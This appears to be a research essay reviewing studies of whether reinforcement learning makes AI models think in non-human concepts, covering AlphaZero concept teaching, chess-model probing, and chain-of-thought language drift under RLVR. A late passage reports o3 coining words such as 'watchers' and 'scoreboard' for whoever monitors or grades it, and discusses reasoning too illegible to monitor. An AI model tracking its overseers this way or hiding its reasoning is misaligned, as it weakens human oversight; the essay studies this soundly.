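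| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

(The published table gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the reported gain of 6 percentage points fits only 16.)

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25 to 46 percent. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 whole puzzles give at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The average gain could still be significant, but a simple test that counts gains and losses and ignores their size gives a p-value of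 0.11.

The researchers acknowledge that a grandmaster might also have improved simply by starting to look for stranger moves after seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions. The study had no control group, but the researchers could have tested this explanation by including final-round puzzles based on concepts the player had not been taught. Kramnik had already studied hundreds of AlphaZero's games for the earlier paper, and because the scores are anonymous, nobody outside the team can tell whether that helped him.

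### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

In one of the puzzles, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster moved it to e3, a natural choice. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, which gives the same position as the grandmaster's move, also with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

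That pawn matters several moves later. In one line AlphaZero calculated, Black castles, the players exchange knights in the center, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black then moves a knight, opening a bishop's attack on the queen. White ignores the attack and takes the knight. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for two pieces worth 6 together. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White stands better, but White would be losing without that pawn.

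The grandmaster had missed the idea, but called it "clever" after seeing AlphaZero's calculations. Strong players know both parts of it, since they often provoke weaknesses with bishop moves and occasionally sacrifice a queen. The new insight is that such a small weakness will justify sacrificing the queen.

Another puzzle for the same concept has little obvious connection to this one. White makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn advance in front of White's own king, an advance players normally avoid. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrict the other side's. That description would fit many good moves, and they admit that it may not be clear what the examples have in common. But the grandmaster who trained on this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

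The direction could represent a real concept that the description fails to capture, or it could combine several ideas. Researchers could check, as in neologism learning, by giving some players the description and others the examples, then comparing how much each group learned.

Much of the difference between AlphaZero and the grandmasters seems to lie in how they weight shared concepts. According to Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to material and more to space and active pieces. In one puzzle, a grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because it let Black keep extra material. AlphaZero also gets no reward for winning quickly, and it has no reason to set traps because its training opponent is as strong as it is. Its ontology would then differ from a grandmaster's mainly in the relations among concepts.

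The study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people are unable to understand, because the researchers kept only those that another network could learn from a few examples. The concepts that failed this test may have been meaningless or harder to teach.

### A chess model with less human-like late layers

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, concluded that the later layers of a chess-playing transformer with 270 million parameters "drift toward alien representations" as the model optimizes for winning. They probed the model for six concepts, including control of the center and knight outposts, where pawns protect a knight deep in enemy territory. Their better probes were 70 to 85 percent accurate in the early layers. By layer 15, close to the output, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 percent,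 where guessing would give 50.

But this model learned from another chess program's estimates, not from rewards for winning. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and used a newer version of Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained the transformer to predict these estimates, which is closer to SFT than to reinforcement learning, and it never played against itself. Human knowledge also entered the training data indirectly, because this version of Stockfish had learned from an earlier one that used human rules of thumb.

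The study therefore can't show what reward training does. Some concepts became harder to read in the late layers of AlphaZero too, so the decline may result more from being near the output than from the kind of training.

Lomasov and colleagues also describe the model as becoming less human-like as it gets better at chess, but they compared the layers of only one finished model, which doesn't show how its concepts changed during training. Ruoss and colleagues also trained smaller, weaker versions, and probing those would test that claim more directly.

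A second experiment used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, which makes memorized openings useless. Experts labeled 240 positions from such games. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions, and the researchers take this as a sign that the model relies on memorized patterns. The abstract reports a drop of 10 to 20 percent, but the full results show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6.

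The drop could also come from the probes. A probe trained to detect outposts in ordinary games may rely on something that tends to accompany them there but not in Chess960, even if the model represents outposts correctly in both. Training new probes on Chess960 alone did not eliminate the drop, but they had only 40 positions per concept to learn from.

The study's results depended heavily on the type of probe. One type received the activations of every token, including the one the simplest probe used, so it could in principle have computed everything the simplest probe did. It still scored about 14 points lower on ordinary chess, so it must have been harder to train.

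### Why a concept can fade without a new one replacing it

A chess network turns a board position into a choice of move or an estimate of who will win. Once the network has used a concept for that purpose, it no longer needs to store the concept separately. Suppose that an early layer represents White's advantage in material, $m$, and in king safety, $s$, and that a late layer keeps only their sum, $m+s$. If $m$ and $s$ are independent and have equal variance, a linear probe for material will have an $r^2$ of 1 in the early layer but only 0.5 in the late one. If the late layer kept only the sum of four such concepts, the $r^2$ would fall to 0.25. The late layer would still represent a concept familiar to chess players, White's overall advantage.

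In their preprint, McGrath and colleagues make the general point with a result from information theory. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so if $c$ is a concept and $z^l$ is the full set of activations at layer $l$, then

$$I(c;z^{l+1}) \le I(c;z^l)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that the activations carry about the concept. Later layers can lose information about a concept or keep it, but never add any. When a probe improves with depth, the network has only made the information easier to read. When a probe gets worse, the network may have discarded the information or put it in a form that the probe can't use.

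A failed probe shows at most that a human concept is missing from a layer, not that an unnamed concept has replaced it. Schut and colleagues came closer than Lomasov and colleagues to showing such a replacement, because they looked for the new concepts.

### What carries over to language models

AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts without human data because they helped it win, so reward training doesn't necessarily lead a model away from human concepts. But AlphaZero started with no human concepts, so its training doesn't show what happens to the ones a language model already has when reward training makes no use of them.

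The discoveries in chess also depended on conditions that most tasks lack. The rules determine who has won, and the program could generate as many new games as it needed. If AlphaZero relied on a strange distinction, its results would show whether the distinction helped it win. RLVR on mathematics and programming comes closest to these conditions. With a reward model, however, a distinction that raised the score might only exploit a flaw in the scoring.

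AlphaZero also got more detailed feedback than a language model usually gets from RLVR. Its search supplied a probability for every move at each position it trained on. RLVR typically gives one result for a whole answer, which makes it harder to reinforce the specific distinction that helped.

Researchers could adapt Schut and colleagues' method to language models trained with RLVR. They could replace the better and worse sequences of moves with successful and failed attempts at the same problem, use a copy of the model saved before RLVR as the student, and replace the human games with solutions written by people. The main difficulty would be that attempts differ in wording and length as well as in quality, so the method might find a direction for long answers that researchers mistake for a new idea.

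## Changes in the language of reasoning under reinforcement learning

AlphaZero can't explain its moves, but language models trained with RLVR usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The automatic check scores only the answer. If a model began to reason with concepts that people lack, people might first notice this in the chain of thought, which has become strange in several models.

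### Mixed languages and odd words

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, an experimental version of its reasoning model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, rewarding only correct answers and a simple format. On a high-school mathematics competition, its score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often by the end of training, partly because the reasoning had grown longer.

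*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) traced the switching to RLVR. On 500 mathematics problems in Chinese, the base model Qwen2.5-32B mixed languages in 15 percent of its answers and its chat version in 9 percent. QwQ-32B-Preview, a related model trained with RLVR, did so in 77 percent, but almost never when the same problems were in English. R1-Zero fits the pattern less well. It mixed languages in only 11 percent of its answers, compared with 27 percent for the finished R1. Li and colleagues think R1-Zero's rate may be low because they always took the model's most likely next token.

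Mixing languages sometimes helps. Blocking English words in QwQ's answers to the Chinese problems lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction improved its accuracy on questions from China's college entrance exam.

The reasoning of OpenAI's models is odd in a different way. A comment on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes the reasoning model o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions." *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reprints an extract from GPT-5's reasoning that was published by METR, an organization that tests AI models. The extract contains the sentence "Ear illusions." and several quotation marks where words should be.

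### Does the illegible text do anything?

Jose found in 2025 that reasoning models sometimes write apparent nonsense in the middle of otherwise valid reasoning. According to Sullivan and Koller, he also found that removing the illegible parts lowers accuracy considerably. They infer that the text helps the model even though people can't read it.

Some of the nonsense Jose found in R1's reasoning probably came from a badly configured server. DeepSeek published R1's parameters, so many companies run their own copies, and Jose had used one of these. The blog post *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated his test on another company's copy, using the same 100 difficult science questions. GPT-4o again graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. The average score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no score was above 5. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40 to 29 percent overall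 and from 78 to 48 percent on the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible.

In a reply to the post, Jose accepted that faulty servers had contaminated his results and that the paper didn't support some of its claims. He still thinks models get some use out of illegible reasoning. Both could be true, because a garbled passage might help a model more than no passage but less than a clear one.

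Deleting a passage could greatly reduce accuracy even if the model didn't rely on the passage's words. A model computes at every token, so deleting text also deletes computation, and it leaves a gap that the model would never have produced. A better test would replace the passage with unrelated nonsense of the same length. If accuracy stayed the same, the words themselves wouldn't matter.

### Measuring the distance from human language

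Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the distance between a model's writing and what people would write in response to the same prompt. Let $x$ be a prompt, $z$ the reasoning text and $y$ the answer. If $P$ gives the probability that people would write each combination of reasoning and answer, and $\pi$ gives the model's probability, the drift is

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y}P(z,y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\right]$$

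This is a KL divergence averaged over the prompts people write. We can't compute it because we don't know $P$, but it is precise enough to prove things about.

The divergence averages over what people write, whereas the penalty in RLHF runs in the opposite direction and averages over what the model writes. The divergence therefore mostly measures what the model has stopped writing, rather than the strange things it has started to write. Drift is only about 0.69 for a model that writes exactly like people half of the time and produces gibberish the other half, but it is infinite for a model that writes flawless English and never gives one answer that people occasionally give.

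### What the three theorems prove

Sullivan and Koller prove that RLVR permits unlimited drift. They treat a training run as any series of models whose average reward never falls. They then imagine a model that always writes the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to be correct. The reward depends only on the answer, so mixing more and more of this model into the starting model keeps raising the reward. As the mixture approaches the imaginary model, the probability of all other reasoning approaches zero and the drift grows without limit.

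They also prove that drift under SFT has a finite limit. Here a training run is any series of models whose average error in predicting the example texts never rises. The proof splits the drift for a given prompt into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,D)+\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\ln\frac{D}{\pi}\right]$$

where $D$ gives the probability of each text in the source of the training examples. The first part is the distance from human language to the examples, which training can't change. The second part depends on how badly the model predicts the examples. It can't grow forever, because a model that gave almost no probability to texts the examples contain would predict them worse than it did at the start.

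Finally, they prove that any limit on drift also limits the reward. The model that earns the most reward always gives the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give answers that this model never gives, so its drift is infinite. Mixing a little of this model into the highest-reward model within a given limit increases the reward, so the mixture must exceed that limit.

### How much the theorems say about real training

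The theorem about RLVR shows what can happen, but not how likely it is. A reward that doesn't depend on the reasoning text gives a model no more incentive to reason in gibberish than in English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this and cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

Their definition of RLVR also leaves out the penalty that developers often add for moving away from the starting model. With this penalty, the ideal solution keeps passing answers in the same proportions to one another as in the starting model, so training would not favor strange reasoning over equally successful ordinary reasoning. In practice, the penalty can be weak. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero's penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the comparison model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, so over 10,400 steps the penalty kept R1-Zero close to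 its own recent versions rather than to the base model.

The proof's limit on drift under SFT is finite but may be too large to matter. It grows with the largest ratio of how likely people are to write a text to how likely the training examples are to contain it. If that ratio is a million for even one text, the limit is at least about a million. By comparison, a model that chose each of 256 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 would drift by at most about 3,000.

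Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also pass on drift from its training examples. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on answers from R1, and Li and colleagues found that two of them mixed languages in 24 and 21 percent of the Chinese problems, almost as often as R1.

The theorem about reward counts a changed answer as drift even if the reasoning text stays the same. For example, if people answer a question correctly 90 percent of the time, whatever reasoning they write first, then a model that writes exactly the same reasoning but makes fewer mistakes has drifted by this measure. So although the theorem sounds the most worrying, it does not necessarily mean that developers must choose between capable models and readable ones.

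| Model's accuracy | Language drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |
| 100% | infinite |

Limiting the drift to 0.37 would lower this model's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. That loss would satisfy the theorem but be too small for anyone to notice. If the definition covered only the reasoning text, the theorem would be false, because a model could write just as people do and still always end with the right answer.

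Sullivan and Koller defend including the answer in the definition of drift. They argue that on a problem people usually get wrong, human reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers, so a model that wrote the same reasoning but ended with the right answer would have to understand the words differently from people. That is a fair point, but the model could instead write the kind of reasoning that the few successful people write. The definition counts this as drift too, because the model has stopped making common mistakes, even though a reader could follow every word.

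A real model needs useful reasoning to reach hard answers, so making it write readably could hurt its performance. Experiments suggest that the loss is small, at least for keeping a model to one language. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without an added reward for the share of words in the target language. The model mixed languages more and more without this reward but stayed consistent with it, doing about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in programming. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites another small model that stopped keeping to one language altogether when its reward covered only accuracy. A similar added reward fixed this without any loss of accuracy. However, a model rewarded for using English words can still use them in unusual ways.

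### Three small models and one set of problems

If reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model, drift needs another explanation. Sullivan and Koller suggest that it happens when a task is new to the model. Training on a familiar task only has to make existing methods more frequent, but on a new task the model has to find a method and may pick up odd ways of writing along with it.

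To test this, they trained base versions of Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 billion) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions. They trained each model five times with SFT on the solutions and five times with RLVR, for 30 runs in all.

Sullivan and Koller couldn't measure drift directly, so they measured how well other models could follow the reasoning. They based the test partly on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, in which Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) argue for judging reasoning text by how much it helps weaker models. Sullivan and Koller cut each text off at ten points, from the very beginning to nine tenths of the way through. Three small chat models then read each piece, without seeing the problem, and guessed the original model's answer. A guess counted as correct if it matched that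 answer, even if the answer was wrong.

A second version of the test used the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training as readers. The last two columns below give the legibility of the RLVR texts minus that of the SFT texts, summed over the cutoff points. For this comparison, the researchers chose copies with similar accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After SFT | Legibility gap, chat models reading | Legibility gap, other runs reading |
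|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Before training, Qwen could solve most of the problems. Its main fault was inventing another problem after answering, which lowered its score because the training reward counted only the last answer. Learning to stop accounted for about two thirds of its gain. Llama and Gemma could solve very few problems before training, and they were the only models whose reasoning became harder to follow under RLVR than under SFT.

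The result fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is weak. Sullivan and Koller compared different models on one task, so another difference between Qwen and the other models could explain the contrast. Training one model on both a familiar task and a new one would be a better test. The task also wasn't completely new to Llama and Gemma, since RLVR can reward only answers that a model already produces. Correct answers were so rare that Sullivan and Koller had to sample at least 64 answers to each problem.

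Low legibility can also have causes other than strange language. SFT trained the models on GSM8K's brief solutions, which go straight to the calculation. Llama's RLVR texts often restate the facts of the problem first, so the numbers that reveal the answer come later. Text that leaves out facts from the problem would also be hard for these readers to follow, though a person who had seen the problem might understand it easily.

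Sullivan and Koller take the last column as evidence that each RLVR run of Llama and Gemma changed in a different way. If so, even a model trained on the same problems might be unable to monitor another's reasoning. But the SFT runs should predict each other's texts well because they all imitated the same solutions, whereas the RLVR runs had no shared text to imitate. Sullivan and Koller could check their interpretation by testing each run on its own texts under the same conditions. If a run predicted its own answers much better than those of the other runs, it would have developed habits that the others lacked.

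They checked that the models were using their written reasoning. When they replaced a model's reasoning with its reasoning for a different problem, the probability of its original answer fell in every run they report. The answers therefore depended on the reasoning text, although none of that text was as strange as the extract from GPT-5.

### Whether strange words mean strange concepts

*How does reinforcement learning affect models* argues that unreadable reasoning suggests a less human way of thinking, because a model's reasoning should stay readable if reinforcement learning only chose among the human-like characters the model learned in pretraining. This argument assumes that changes in a model's words reflect changes in its concepts.

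Unusual wording in a model's reasoning often expresses a familiar concept. In one of its Chinese answers, QwQ uses the English word "undefined" when discussing division by zero. Li and colleagues point out that the word is shorter and more precise than the Chinese alternatives, one of which can mean "meaningless" and the other "not yet defined". Mathematics students know the concept. Sullivan and Koller give an example of the style that users call "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only owners can merge.

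One of Sullivan and Koller's own examples of drift is similar. In the problem, a man takes his new dog to a groomer who charges $100 and offers a 30 percent discount. After RLVR, Llama writes that the $100 is "the total cost of the dog", subtracts the discount, and correctly concludes that the grooming costs $70. Sullivan and Koller think the model confuses the price of the dog with the price of the grooming. But since its calculation is right, it may just be using a careless name for the price of the grooming.

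Some strange words may not carry any concept. The commenter who quoted o3 doubts that "disclaim disclaim" is more efficient or expressive than English, since there would then be no reason to repeat the word. They think o3's style changed gradually because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person.

Ordinary words with new meanings are harder to spot. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied copies of o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be monitoring or grading it from outside the situation described in the prompt. The researchers found these uses only after a lot of manual reading, whereas words like "disclaim" and "illusions" stood out. A legibility test could also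 miss them, because the sentences they appear in are still easy to read.

Even these words don't clearly show a new concept, since "whatever is grading me" is a short description that anyone can understand. "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organization, is a more interesting case. METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly stated that it was being tested but wrongly named organizations such as Redwood as the tester. OpenAI's researchers suggest that this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. The model may group these things under a concept that English has no word for, or it may just be using a familiar name loosely, as people do when they call every vacuum cleaner a Hoover.

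### Combining the text with activations

The text alone can't settle what "Redwood" or "scoreboard" means to a model. None of these studies compared the activations at a strange word with those at its plain equivalent, which would be the obvious next step. With copies of a model saved before, during and after RLVR, researchers could do the following:

1. Collect passages that contain the word from each copy, and record what it seems to refer to.
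2. Write a plain version of each passage, for example with "the grader" instead of "the scoreboard".
3. Let the model continue from both versions. If it reaches the same answers equally often, the plain phrase captures whatever the word contributed.
4. Compare the activations for the two versions a few tokens after the word, because at the word itself they will differ simply because the words do.
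5. Look for a direction that separates the new uses of the word from its old ones, and test whether the copy saved before RLVR already has that direction.
6. Remove the direction from the trained model's activations without changing the text, and check whether its answers change. Removing random directions of the same size would show how much damage any such change does.

If the plain phrase works as well as "scoreboard" and the direction existed before RLVR, the word is a new name for an old concept. This would resemble the maze experiment, in which training attached an existing direction to an emoji. If neither replacing the word nor deleting it makes a difference, the word is probably just a verbal habit.

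The word would more likely stand for a new concept if the direction were missing before RLVR, removing the direction changed the answers, and no short description could replace the word. Researchers should also run the activation tests on passages in ordinary English, because a model could learn a new way of grouping faulty programs and still use the word "bug" for all of them.
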